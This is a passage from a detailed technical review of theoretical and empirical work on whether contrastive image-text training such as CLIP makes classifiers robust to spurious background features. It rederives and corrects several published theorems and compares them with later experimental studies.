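| Different classes only | 3 to 2 | 63.1% | 79.1% |

Among cows alone, a clear cow is no more likely to stand on grass than a faint one, so same-class comparisons give the background no weight, which supports the mechanism. But removing those comparisons lowers accuracy on conflict examples by only six points, to a level still nearly twice the supervised bound of one third, so much of the advantage must come from elsewhere. The true pairs still reward weight on the animal, because each cow's caption reflects how clear that cow is. The prompt also still leaves out the grass.

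Xue and colleagues also compare image-text contrastive learning with supervised contrastive learning, which trains an image encoder without captions by pulling together images that have the same label. Averaging over each class removes the $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ term. The encoder reduces each image to a single number, $z_{\text{core}}+(2p-1)z_{\text{spu}}$, which weights animal and background almost equally, and no linear classifier can then separate the two. In Theorem F.1, they conclude that accuracy is at most about 50% overall and close to zero on conflict examples, but their proof takes $\Phi(0)$ to be 0 when it is one half. With $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, the correct figures are 50% on conflict examples and about 74% overall. This is still worse than image-text contrastive learning, but the accuracy on conflict examples is better than the bound for ordinary supervised learning. The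 corrected result therefore does not support their statement that supervised contrastive learning exacerbates the problem.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

To support their claim of effective robustness, Xue and colleagues also calculate in-distribution accuracy, again with $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$. From the proof by Sagawa and colleagues, they infer that the supervised classifier puts more than 1.51 times as much weight on the background as on the animal. Nearly all in-distribution images are agreement examples, so the classifier's in-distribution accuracy is at least $\Phi(2.51)$, or 99.4%. For the contrastive model they report 93.93%, but their expression, $\Phi(1.5)$, equals 93.3%.

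| | In distribution | Conflict examples | True distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | at least 99.4% | at most 33.3% | at most 66.7% |
| Contrastive learning | 93.3% | 69.1% | 81.2% |

The supervised classifier is more accurate than the contrastive model in distribution and less accurate out of distribution, as they claim. In distribution, the contrastive model makes at least eleven times as many errors. Radford and colleagues saw a milder trade-off between in-distribution accuracy and robustness when they fitted a classifier to CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's labels.

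### Do animals vary more than backgrounds?

Xue and colleagues motivate the model by saying that cows come in many shapes and colours while grass is often a plain green surface, which is plausible for a pasture. In the theorem, however, cows vary along the same axis that separates them from camels, so an unusual cow is one that looks more like a camel. Real cows can also differ in ways that don't make them more camel-like, such as having a brown or a spotted coat.

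Suppose coat colour is a third feature, unrelated to both class and background, and the core feature is exactly +1 or −1. The contrastive encoders would learn coat colour because it helps match images to captions. But the prompt "a photo of a cow" doesn't specify coat colour, so that feature drops out of the score, which then gives the animal a weight of 1 and the background a weight of $2p-1$. If the background matched the class in all but one of 2,001 images, a cow on sand would score 0.001 and a cow on grass 1.999. Even a little noise would then bring accuracy close to chance on images where the animal and background conflict. The mathematics therefore supports a narrower claim than the example of the varied herd suggests, because variation in coat colour alone would not prevent these errors.

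In some classes, the core feature varies less than the background. An ice hockey puck is a small black disc that looks much the same in every photograph, while the players, their shirts and the rink vary. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures that show a class's usual surroundings without the object itself. A strong classifier labelled every puck-free hockey picture in the test "puck". It had never learned the puck itself, because the puck is so small in the training images and sometimes not visible at all. *SpurLens* (2025) lists a goalie's stick as a spurious cue for pucks in three language models that accept images. The models wrongly reported a puck 8.7 to 12 percentage points more often when the cue was present.

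Reversing the spreads in the data model also reverses the ranking of the two methods. With $\sigma_{\text{core}}=0.1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}=1$, and still one exception in 2,001 images, the contrastive weights are 1.01 on the core feature and 0.999 on the background, which gives about 50% accuracy on conflict examples. A supervised classifier can now separate the training images by the core feature with almost no memorization, so it would get nearly all conflict examples right. Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues are consistent with this. Larger models did worse on the rare combinations only when the spurious features were at least as informative as the core ones, and otherwise they did better.

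Real classifiers nevertheless failed on the puck, so something else must have led them to rely on the rink. Sagawa and colleagues warn that their assumption about noise may not always apply, and that a core feature might be accurate but too complex for training to favour it. *Complexity Matters* (2024) supports the point about complexity. It found that spurious features simpler than the core feature slowed its learning, and that even those of similar complexity could slow it substantially.

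A classifier can also rely on a spurious feature because that feature has a larger scale. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) study almost the same model of cows and camels, but scale up the background so that gradient descent learns it faster. They prove that a linear classifier ends up relying on the background if the images contain noise it can use to memorize them, and on the animal if they don't. In their illustration the animal predicts the class perfectly, so this failure can occur even when the core feature doesn't vary much.

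Variation can even make a background easier to learn. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They treat a spurious feature as simple when its variance is large in some direction, and their bound on the model's reliance on that feature depends on this variance. The two results do not conflict, because their variance includes the difference between grass and sand, whereas $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$ measures only how much one patch of grass differs from another. Together, the results show that "the background varies less" is too vague to determine which feature a model will use.

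Supervised learning can thus fail for several reasons, most of which do not depend on how much the core feature varies, but the guarantee for contrastive learning does. Without the extra $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, the animal and the background have almost equal weight in this model, and the contrastive classifier labels a cow on sand almost at random.

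## Case 2: features that appear in the captions of other classes

In the second data model of Xue and colleagues, the core feature is equally clear in every image of its class, and the contrastive model's advantage comes from images of other classes.

In an example from Xue and colleagues, most pictures of trees show green leaves, so a classifier can learn to recognize trees by their colour. Leafless trees also appear in the training data, but in the background of pictures labelled "wolf" or "ski resort". Supervised training does little to teach a classifier to recognize these trees, because a bare tree doesn't help it identify a wolf. But if the caption of the wolf picture mentions the bare tree, training a model to match images to captions rewards it for recognizing the tree. They call this inter-class feature sharing.

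### Classes in pairs

The model has $2m$ classes in $m$ pairs. Each pair has one core feature and one spurious feature, so an image has $2m$ features in total. For any given pair, they take these values:

| Image | Pair's core feature | Pair's spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| First class of the pair, training | $+1$ | $+\alpha$ |
| Second class of the pair, training | $-1$ | $-\alpha$ |
| Either class of the pair, true distribution | $+1$ or $-1$, by class | $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$, at random |
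| Any class outside the pair | $+\beta$ or $-\beta$, at random | $+\alpha\beta$ or $-\alpha\beta$, at random |

The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the spurious feature. The number $\beta$, at least 0 and below 1, says how strongly a feature shows up in images of other classes. The two signs in the last row are independent, so a tree behind a wolf is as likely to be bare as green. Captions report every feature in full. (The pairing is a mathematical convenience, since a tree has no natural opposite.)

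### Why the supervised classifier still picks green

Theorem 4.7 assumes that there is no noise and that every possible training vector appears equally often. It then limits the accuracy of supervised learning on the true distribution to

$$50\%+\frac{2}{(1+\alpha^2)(1-\beta)^2-8}.$$

For $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$ this is about 55%, although Xue and colleagues give the looser figure of 60%. The bound falls below 100%, and so is informative, only if $(1+\alpha^2)(1-\beta)^2$ exceeds 12. With $\beta=1/3$, that requires $\alpha$ above 5.1.

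The symmetry of the model gives a more precise answer. As in the first case, gradient descent approaches the smallest weights that separate the training images by a fixed margin. Flipping the signs of one pair's two features swaps its two classes and leaves the rest of the training set unchanged, so a class must have zero weight on any other pair's features. Each class has weight $p$ on its own core feature and $q$ on its own spurious feature, and its partner has the same weights with opposite signs. A training image scores $p+\alpha q$ for its own class and at most $\beta(p+\alpha q)$ for a class in another pair. The margin condition is $(1-\beta)(p+\alpha q)\ge 1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy it have $q=\alpha p$.

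On a conflict example, the right class's score is $p-\alpha q=(1-\alpha^2)p$, and its partner's score is the negative of that. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the partner always has the higher score, so supervised accuracy is exactly 50%, even for values of $\alpha$ where the published bound is uninformative.

The classifier relies on green because green is large. A weight of 0.1 on a feature of size 10 changes the score as much as a weight of 1 on a feature of size 1, and adds only a hundredth as much to the sum of squared weights. The bare trees in wolf pictures don't correct this, because on those pictures the classifier only has to score "tree" below "wolf", which it can do while relying mostly on green. Memorization plays no part in this failure, since there is no noise to memorize.

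### What the other classes add to the matrix

The contrastive scores depend on the cross-covariance matrix, and one can fill in its entries for a pair by going through the classes. In the pair's own images, the square of the core feature is 1. In images from each of the other $m-1$ pairs it is $\beta^2$, whatever the sign. Core times spurious is $\alpha$ in the pair's own training images, because the signs always agree there. In all other images it is $+\alpha\beta^2$ half the time and $-\alpha\beta^2$ the other half, which averages zero. The block of the matrix for one pair is therefore

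$$\frac{1}{m}\begin{pmatrix}1+(m-1)\beta^2 & \alpha\\ \alpha & \alpha^2\big(1+(m-1)\beta^2\big)\end{pmatrix},$$

and all entries that link different pairs are zero. Appearances in other classes raise the same-feature entries on the diagonal but leave the cross-feature entries alone.

As before, the prompt for a class contains only its core feature. With $A=1+(m-1)\beta^2$ and the common factor $1/m$ dropped, the score weights the core feature by $A$ and the spurious feature by $\alpha$. In the supervised classifier, the ratio of core to spurious weight was 1 to $\alpha$, so feature sharing amounts to replacing the 1 with $A$.

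A conflict example scores $A-\alpha^2$ with the right prompt and $\alpha^2-A$ with the partner's prompt. With a prompt from another pair it can score up to $\beta(A+\alpha^2)$, if both of that pair's features happen to point to that class. The right prompt wins in every case if

$$(1-\beta)A>(1+\beta)\alpha^2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta^2m>\frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta)}{1-\beta}-1+\beta^2.$$

The second form is the condition in Theorem 4.8. Under this condition, zero-shot accuracy on the true distribution is 100%. Both methods also reach 100% accuracy on the training distribution.

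If $\beta=0$, no feature appears outside its own pair, and $A=1$ for any number of classes. The contrastive weights have the same ratio as the supervised ones, so the contrastive model also gets every conflict example wrong when $\alpha$ is above 1. Supervised contrastive learning loses the benefit even when $\beta$ is positive, because averaging over a class cancels the random features from other pairs and so removes the evidence that trees need not be green. Xue and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on the resulting embeddings gets 50% accuracy, and that no linear classifier on them can exceed 75%.

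### How many classes it takes

With $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, the condition is $A>200$. Since $A=1+(m-1)/9$, there must be more than 1,792 pairs, or about 3,600 classes. With $\alpha=6$ there must be more than 640 pairs, or about 1,300 classes, and the supervised bound is 74%. These are the scores of a conflict example for $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$ as the number of pairs grows:

| Pairs | Right class | Its partner | Best class from another pair | Prediction |
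|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −88 | 88 | 37.3 | partner |
| 1,000 | 12 | −12 | 70.7 | unrelated class |
| 2,000 | 123.1 | −123.1 | 107.7 | right class |

With 1,000 pairs, the model already scores the right class above its partner, so it would be correct if those were the only two prompts. But among so many other pairs, there is almost always one whose two features both point to the same class, and that class gets the highest score. Accuracy therefore stays at about 50% until the number of pairs passes the threshold, then jumps to 100%. The jump is sudden because every feature in the model has a fixed size.

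A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on the core feature, as Xue and colleagues say, but it also makes the unrelated classes stronger competitors. For $\alpha=10$, the required number of pairs falls from about 12,100 at $\beta=0.1$ to 1,110 at $\beta=0.6$, then rises to about 2,350 at $\beta=0.9$.

Weaker spurious features are much easier to overcome. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1/3$, 65 pairs (130 classes) are enough, while the supervised classifier still gets only 50%. This case is arguably the best one for the theory because it needs only a modest number of classes, but the published bound does not show it.

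Several thousand classes may not be too many for a model trained on captions from the whole web, but the requirement that every image contain some trace of every pair's features is harder to meet. A real wolf picture might show a tree and some snow, but not traces of 1,800 other things. Suppose a pair's features appeared together in only one in a hundred images of other classes and were absent from the rest. Then $A$ would be $1+(m-1)\beta^2/100$, and for $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$ the condition would require about 179,000 pairs. The captions must also mention these background details, and the next case covers how often.

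The embeddings also need enough dimensions to represent all these features, about 3,600 in the main example, while those of OpenAI's released CLIP models have between 512 and 1,024. Smaller embeddings would lose the core features first, because the spurious features are ten times as large and the strongest patterns in the matrix are almost purely spurious.

### Trees that are green everywhere

The assumption that every possible vector appears in training cannot literally hold, because with 1,793 pairs each class has $2^{3584}$ possible vectors. Xue and colleagues say they made this assumption and the one about noise for simplicity, and that the conclusions extend to large samples with reasonable noise. This is plausible for the contrastive model because it depends on averages, which stabilize long before every combination has occurred.

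The independence of core and spurious features outside their own classes is a much more serious assumption. Trees in the background of wolf pictures are often green too, for the same reason that trees in tree pictures are. Let $r$ be the share of other-class images in which a pair's two features agree in sign, minus the share in which they disagree. The theorem assumes $r=0$. For any other value, the weight on the spurious feature becomes $\alpha\big(1+(m-1)\beta^2r\big)$, so it also grows with the number of classes. However many classes there are, the model can then be perfect only if

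$$r<\frac{1-\beta}{(1+\beta)\alpha^2}.$$

For $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$ the limit is 0.005, so the two features may agree in at most 50.25% of the other images. For $\alpha=2$ they may agree in up to 56.25%. Feature sharing can therefore break a correlation that occurs only in one class's images, but it fails if the spurious feature is strong and correlates even slightly with the core feature in other images.

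None of Xue and colleagues' experiments isolates this mechanism, but several studies of real CLIP models bear on it. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) measured how much more often than chance two words appear together in 400 million web captions. They then generated 200,000 images that each combined an ImageNet object with a second object, and tested a CLIP model trained on those captions. Accuracy on the ImageNet object was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the least associated pairs than for the 5% with the most associated. The gap was only slightly smaller for a much larger model. These images were synthetic, but there was also a 10-point gap when they pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs.

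If CLIP had separated objects from those they usually appear with as completely as Theorem 4.8 predicts, the second object should have mattered less. However, the word counts cover all captions, so they don't show whether a correlation holds only within one class or across all classes.

One can also look for the matrix's two kinds of entry inside a trained model. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each combination of a caption phrase and an image region adds to the similarity score. In photographs with two different objects, a phrase and its own object contributed positively 97.1% of the time, and a phrase and the other object contributed negatively 65.6% of the time. CLIP therefore often does better than the linear model, whose cross-feature weights are never below zero. But in scenes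 whose objects usually appear together, such as tennis courts, bathrooms and kitchens, the contributions between different objects were often positive. Such scenes made up about half of the cases in which the models failed to connect a phrase to its object. The method is approximate, but the failures occur where one would expect if objects stay correlated across many kinds of picture.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for feature sharing. It tested CLIP on photographs with combinations of objects that never occurred together in the training data. When retrieving the image that matched a caption, the models did about as well on these as on familiar combinations, and the training frequency of the individual objects predicted their success. Objects in the training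 data are far from independent, as Wiedemer and colleagues point out, so CLIP can evidently separate them to a useful degree without the independence that the theorem assumes. The test was less strict than classification, because the caption named several objects and the right image only had to be among the top ten.

An experiment by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* may be the closest to a direct test. They trained CLIP models on photographs and several kinds of artwork, then tested them on sketches of classes that had no sketches in the training data. If features learned in one class help with others, adding sketches of other classes to the training data should raise accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%, when those other classes were among the possible answers, but rose to 36.9% when they were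 not.

In Kempf and colleagues' training data, only some of the possible classes appeared as sketches, so the sketch style became a spurious feature. They suspected that the model learned to assume a sketch must show one of those classes. This shortcut can't arise in data model 2, because every feature appears at random in all the other classes.

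## Case 3: captions that say more or less about the image

Both sets of theorems so far assume that captions describe everything in the image, including how clearly each cow looks like a cow and whether a bare tree stands behind the wolf. Real captions leave most of this out, so Xue and colleagues repeat their analysis for captions that omit some features. They prove that only some omissions reduce accuracy on conflict examples, although their conference poster simplifies the result to an arrow from lower richness to lower robustness.

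### Leaving out how the animal looks

In the first data model, a cow's core feature is 1 plus a random deviation. The image always shows the exact core feature and background, but the caption may not. With probability $\pi_{\text{core}}$, the caption gives the core feature's exact value. Otherwise it gives only the class average, 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, much as the word "cow" alone would. Similarly, $\pi_{\text{spu}}$ is the probability that the caption gives the exact look of the background instead of just grass or sand.

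Write the image's core feature as $y+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$. The caption's core feature is $y+\psi\varepsilon$, where $\psi$ is 1 with probability $\pi_{\text{core}}$ and 0 otherwise. The average of their product is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y+\varepsilon)(y+\psi\varepsilon)\big]=1+\pi_{\text{core}}\,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2.$$

The covariance between the image's background and the caption's core feature stays at $2p-1$ because the deviation is unrelated to the background. With the usual prompt, the model therefore gives the animal a weight of $A=1+\pi_{\text{core}}\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ and the background a weight of $B=2p-1$. Putting these weights into the formula from Case 1 gives its accuracy on conflict examples. This is Theorem 5.2 with the published $\pi_{\text{core}}^2$ corrected to $\pi_{\text{core}}$, which the appendix proof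 and the calculation above both give.

For $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, with $p$ close to 1 and $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$ close to 0, the formula gives:

| $\pi_{\text{core}}$ | Weights, animal to background | Conflict examples | Agreement examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 63.1% | 95.2% | 79.1% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 81.2% |

(With the misprinted square, the middle row would show 57.9% on conflict examples.) Adding detail to half the captions raises accuracy on conflict examples by 13 points, and adding it to the other half raises it by only six more. But detail lowers accuracy on agreement examples from 97.7% to 93.3%, and nearly all in-distribution images are agreement examples.

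The middle row has the same weights as the earlier model trained on full captions without comparing images with captions of the same class. Omitting the animal's appearance from half the captions is therefore as harmful as removing all the same-class comparisons. At $\pi_{\text{core}}=0$, those comparisons no longer help, because the captions for a clear cow and a faint cow have the same core feature.

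### Captions that are only labels

Xue and colleagues' first data model does not support their claim that captions that are merely labels bring no gain in robustness. Even the top row of the table, at 50% on conflict examples, is above the supervised bound of one third.

The accuracy is also 50% when the caption gives only the class, so that its features are $(y,0)$. Naming the background in the caption therefore doesn't explain the result. The caption's core feature still has a covariance of 1 with the animal in the image and $2p-1$ with the background, and the accuracy with the prompt $(1,0)$ depends only on these two numbers. The corrected figure for supervised contrastive learning, which trains on labels alone, is also 50%.

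The advantage over the supervised classifier comes from the simplified loss. When the captions are labels, the weight on each feature is half the difference between its averages for cows and camels. A supervised classifier's weights also depend on how reliably each feature indicates the class in training, which favours the background, and the classifier can memorize the exceptions.

CLIP's softmax loss may not have this advantage. Suppose a batch contains $n_c$ copies of the caption for class $c$, and let $s_c$ be an image's similarity to that caption. For an image of class $y$, the image-to-text half of the loss is then

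$$-\ln\frac{e^{s_y/\tau}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{s_c/\tau}}.$$

Apart from the factors $n_c$, this is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with the caption embeddings as its weights. So the statement about labels could well be true for CLIP even though it is false for the linear model.

### Details of the background

The probability $\pi_{\text{spu}}$ does not appear in the accuracy formula because it affects only the covariance between the background in images and the background in captions, and the zero in the prompt cancels that entry. Xue and colleagues conclude that describing variation in the spurious feature has minimal effect on robustness.

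This conclusion depends on the neutral prompt. Suppose the cow prompt has the features $(1,0.5)$ because the text encoder associates cows with grass, and backgrounds vary as much as animals do, with both spreads equal to 1. If captions fully describe the animals but only name the type of background, accuracy on conflict examples is 63.4%. If they also describe every background in detail, accuracy falls to 56.2%. This difference almost disappears under the theorem's assumption of a much smaller $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$. With a neutral prompt, leaving the background out of the captions would make no difference in this model either, although it does in the theorems of Case 5.

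### Mentioning the bare tree behind the wolf

In the second data model, contrastive learning uses trees in images of other classes to separate trees from green leaves, which works only if the captions mention those trees. Xue and colleagues now assume that a caption always mentions the core feature of the image's class and mentions each other feature independently with probability $\pi$.

This changes one number in the earlier calculation. A tree in a wolf picture contributes to the covariance only if the caption mentions it, so the weight on the core feature becomes

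$$A=1+(m-1)\,\pi\beta^2,$$

while the weight on the spurious feature stays at $\alpha$. As before, the right prompt beats all the others if $(1-\beta)A>(1+\beta)\alpha^2$. Solving for $\pi$ gives the threshold in Theorem 5.4:

$$\tilde\pi=\frac{(1+\beta)\alpha^2-1+\beta}{(1-\beta)\beta^2(m-1)}.$$

Accuracy on the true distribution is 100% if $\pi$ is above $\tilde\pi$ and at most 50% if it is below. With $\beta=1/3$, the thresholds are:

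| Pairs of classes | Strong spurious feature ($\alpha=10$) | Weaker spurious feature ($\alpha=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | impossible | 0.64 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.006 |

If $\pi=0$, the captions are labels, so $A=1$ and the weights have the same ratio as in the supervised classifier. Using labels as captions therefore brings no gain here.

For $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, the threshold for $\pi$ is exactly $1791/(m-1)$. An average caption mentions $\pi(m-1)$ core features from other pairs, so it must mention more than 1,791 of them, however many classes there are. With 10,000 pairs, that is only 18% of the features, but it is still too many for CLIP's text encoder, which accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). With $\alpha=2$ the number falls to 63, still far more than an ordinary caption names.

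The theorem also assumes that captions mention features at random. People may be more likely to mention a tree when something about it is unusual, and the result is extremely sensitive to this. In an example with 2,000 pairs, $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, captions mention 10% of the core features from other pairs, far below the threshold. If they mention trees 0.9 percentage points more often when the trees are bare than when they are green, and likewise for every other pair, the spurious weight drops to about zero and accuracy rises to 100%. If they mention green trees more often by the same amount, the spurious weight doubles. If they mention bare trees more often by two points, the model overcorrects and gets the green trees wrong. When spurious features are strong, small habits in what people choose to mention can therefore matter more than how much they write.

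### Coloured digits with simulated captions

Xue and colleagues tested Theorem 5.2 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits had a background in one of three shades of blue, and 99.5% of the high digits had one in one of three shades of red. The remaining 0.5% of each group had the other colour. In the test set, the six shades appeared at random, so colour did not predict the class.

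Each caption was a list of 200 numbers. The first number stood for the digit, from −4.5 for a 0 to 4.5 for a 9, and the second for the shade, from −2.5 for dark blue to 2.5 for dark red. The rest were zero, and all 200 had a little noise added. With probability $\pi_{\text{core}}$ the caption used the digit's own value, and otherwise the average for its class, −2.5 or 2.5. Shades were handled the same way, with probability $\pi_{\text{spu}}$. A small convolutional network encoded the images, and a linear map encoded the captions.

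When the captions were specific enough about the digit, the contrastive model was more accurate on the test set than a supervised network of the same design. Lowering $\pi_{\text{core}}$ reduced the contrastive model's accuracy significantly, while changing $\pi_{\text{spu}}$ had little effect. Both results match the theorem, even though the image encoder was nonlinear and the loss was CLIP's softmax loss. The supervised network had the highest in-distribution accuracy, so a better fit to the training distribution cannot explain the contrastive model's advantage.

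However, the supervised network was told only whether a digit was low or high, while the captions gave its exact value. The captions therefore also distinguished a 2 from a 3, and colour doesn't help with that distinction because both digits usually appear on blue. Training a classifier on all ten digit labels would encourage it to learn shapes in the same way. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that finer supervision helps, but not whether the contrastive loss does.

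The simulated captions also place the digits on a line, with 4 next to 5 and 0 far from both. This follows the first data model, which assumes that examples vary along the axis that separates the classes. The words "four" and "five" don't encode this order, and most descriptions of cows don't encode a comparable one.

### Real captions on frozen encoders

For real photographs, Xue and colleagues used two captioned collections. COCO contains everyday scenes with human-written captions and labels for 80 kinds of object. Conceptual Captions contains about 3.3 million image-caption pairs from web pages, some with machine-generated labels. From the labelled pairs, they kept images whose predicted label was an ImageNet class with a confidence of at least 0.6, then kept only classes with 100 to 10,000 images. This left 296,801 images in 316 classes, with 70% of the images used for training.

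They measured in-distribution accuracy on held-out images from the same collection, and out-of-distribution accuracy as the average over six test sets: ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, sketches, artistic renditions, photographs that classifiers often misclassify, and household objects in cluttered scenes. For the COCO models, they used only the 320 ImageNet classes that correspond to COCO's 80 classes.

To save computation in the main comparison, they froze the image and text encoders of a pretrained CLIP model and trained only a small three-layer network on top of each. The supervised model had one such network on top of the same frozen image encoder. They varied the width of these networks from 16 to 8,192 units, which gave 11 points for each method, and the contrastive points lay above the supervised trend on both collections. The result on Conceptual Captions was the same with four different CLIP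 image encoders.

The contrastive models were not clearly more accurate on the shifted images. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that out-of-distribution accuracies looked comparable because the contrastive models had lower in-distribution accuracy. They expect a larger advantage with more data. Under the definition of effective robustness, a model that does worse on ordinary images and equally well on shifted ones counts as more robust, even though switching to it would not improve accuracy on either.

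The labels could have produced part of this gap. On Conceptual Captions, a machine labeled both the training images and the held-out images. A supervised model can learn that machine's systematic mistakes, which raises its accuracy in distribution but not on ImageNet. A model trained on captions never sees those labels, so it could be above the trend line without relying less on spurious features.

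Because the encoders were frozen, the experiment also can't show whether contrastive training creates robust features. It tests only how a small network uses them, since both methods started from image features that CLIP had learned from 400 million image-text pairs. The contrastive model also used CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from the same pairs, while the supervised model did not.

A further comparison suggests that the prompts matter. Xue and colleagues trained the same small networks with supervised contrastive learning and with SimCLR, which uses no captions and matches two altered versions of the same image. They then trained a linear classifier on labels for each. Both methods showed almost the same robustness as ordinary supervised learning, and the image-text model again did better. The three methods that performed alike have quite different losses, but they all fit their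 final classifier to labels, while the image-text model used prompts. Fitting a linear classifier to the image-text model's embeddings too would have shown how much of its advantage came from the prompts, as it did when Radford and colleagues tried it on CLIP.

### Cutting captions down and removing comparisons

To test the effect of caption richness, Xue and colleagues replaced each caption with the image's label and retrained the small networks. Robustness declined on both collections. They report that it also declined for complete CLIP models trained on COCO, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top five. The COCO result is more informative because no encoder had already been pretrained on full captions.

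Shortening captions to the object's name does not show which theorem explains the result. Replacing "a shaggy brown cow beside a bare tree" with "cow" removes the description of the cow, which matters in the first data model, and the mention of the tree, which matters in the second. It also removes most of the language the text encoder could learn from. A test of each theorem separately would remove descriptions of the main object from one set of captions and mentions of other objects from another.

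In the remaining experiment, Xue and colleagues tested intra-class contrasting by changing CLIP's loss so that it no longer compared an image with captions of other images in the same class. With the frozen encoders, this had no evident effect, which they attribute to the limited capacity of the small networks. They then trained complete models from scratch on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, and in these models the change reduced robustness.

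The missing effect counts somewhat against the theory, because a small network on fixed features is the set-up closest to the linear model, where same-class comparisons help without extra capacity. But the linear model predicts only a small effect. In Case 1, removing the comparisons lowered overall accuracy by about two points, and a difference that small could easily go unnoticed among models of different widths.

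Only the coloured digits tested a spurious feature directly. The ImageNet variants change the style, source and difficulty of the pictures at once, so a drop in robustness on them doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied more on backgrounds.

### Later tests of detailed captions

Several other studies have varied the captions, mostly to improve accuracy in general. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), a controlled study cited by Xue and colleagues, found that one descriptive pair from COCO was worth two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC. Fang and colleagues also got better results from fuller captions on ImageNet-Captions, though the variants they compared differed in size. Returns diminish quickly here too. *MobileCLIP2* (2025) describes an earlier project that generated five synthetic captions per image and got most of the benefit from the first one or two.

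Models trained on longer captions can even be much less accurate. *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (2025) reports 58.4% accuracy on ImageNet for a CLIP model trained on short captions and 34.6% for one trained on long generated captions. The second model was trained on 512 million samples instead of 1.28 billion, which must account for some of the difference. But LIFT, a method that uses a fixed text encoder based on a large language model, roughly matched CLIP with short captions and beat it by an average of 11 points with long ones. CLIP's text encoder therefore seems to make poor use of long captions. The theorems don't cover this problem, because their captions are vectors from which a linear encoder can recover every feature.

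Tests under distribution shift are fewer and less direct. *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on images with generated captions generalize better to shifted versions of CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. Some of these test sets add corruptions such as noise and blur, and another contains newly collected images similar to the originals. None of them breaks the link between an object and its usual background.

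In one of its side experiments, accuracy fell significantly when plain templates replaced the generated captions as class descriptions at test time. In the theorems, a plain prompt protects the model because it leaves out the background, whereas descriptions built from captions can include a class's usual background, like the cow prompt $(1,0.5)$. Such descriptions may therefore raise accuracy on corrupted images but lower it on images like a cow on sand.

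*AspectCLIP* (2026) changes the training objective to allow for the many possible descriptions of one image. It improved accuracy on ImageNet-V2, sketches and renditions. A linear classifier on its embeddings also scored higher on ImageNet itself (36.8%, compared with 35.5% for CLIP), so some of the improvement may be movement along the trend line. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) used generated captions to train CLIP to withstand adversarial attacks, which are tiny deliberate changes to an image's pixels. Resistance to these attacks would not show whether a model ignores spurious features such as the grass.

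In the best-controlled of these experiments, *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on the same 373,528 images under eight caption conditions, which differed in how often a caption correctly stated a spatial relation, such as one object being to the left of another. Even when every caption stated the relation correctly, the models averaged 50.0% accuracy at telling left from right, which is chance. Accuracy showed no upward trend as more captions stated the relation, and captions that were wrong half the time gave indistinguishable results.

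This could not happen in the linear model. If a feature is visible in the images and the captions report it correctly, its covariance is positive and the encoders learn it. Captions that are wrong half the time reduce the covariance to zero. But the trained text encoders gave "left" and "right" nearly identical embeddings, with a cosine similarity of 0.987. *Discarded or Unreachable?* attributes this to the loss, which does not require the encoders to separate two words that people use in nearly the same contexts. Left and right may be an unusually hard case, and the experiment did not involve distribution shift. Still, the encoders failed to learn a detail that every caption mentioned, whereas under Theorems 5.2 and 5.4 a detail is learned once captions mention it often enough.

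## Case 4: a background feature strong enough to win

In the first data model of Xue and colleagues, grass and sand had average values of +1 and −1, which made the background as strong a signal as the average animal. Wang and colleagues keep this model but let the background be stronger. They prove that the contrastive model then misclassifies at least half of the conflict examples. They conclude that CLIP's objective gives no extra protection against spurious features, although Xue and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with almost the same mathematics.

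### The condition on the background

The class and the core feature are the same as in Case 1, and $\sigma$ now stands for $\sigma_{\text{core}}$. The spurious feature averages $\mu$ on grass ($a=1$) and $-\mu$ on sand ($a=-1$), where $\mu$ is the strength of the background, which was 1 in Case 1.

Theorem 1 assumes that the animal varies more than the background, that the background matches the class in nearly all training images, and that images and captions have very many dimensions. It then adds one condition:

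$$\mu\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2+2}{2}.$$

For $\sigma=1$, the background must be at least 1.5 times as strong as the average animal. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a background that takes up a relatively large part of the image. A photo of a cow in a pasture could fit this description, since most of its pixels may be grass.

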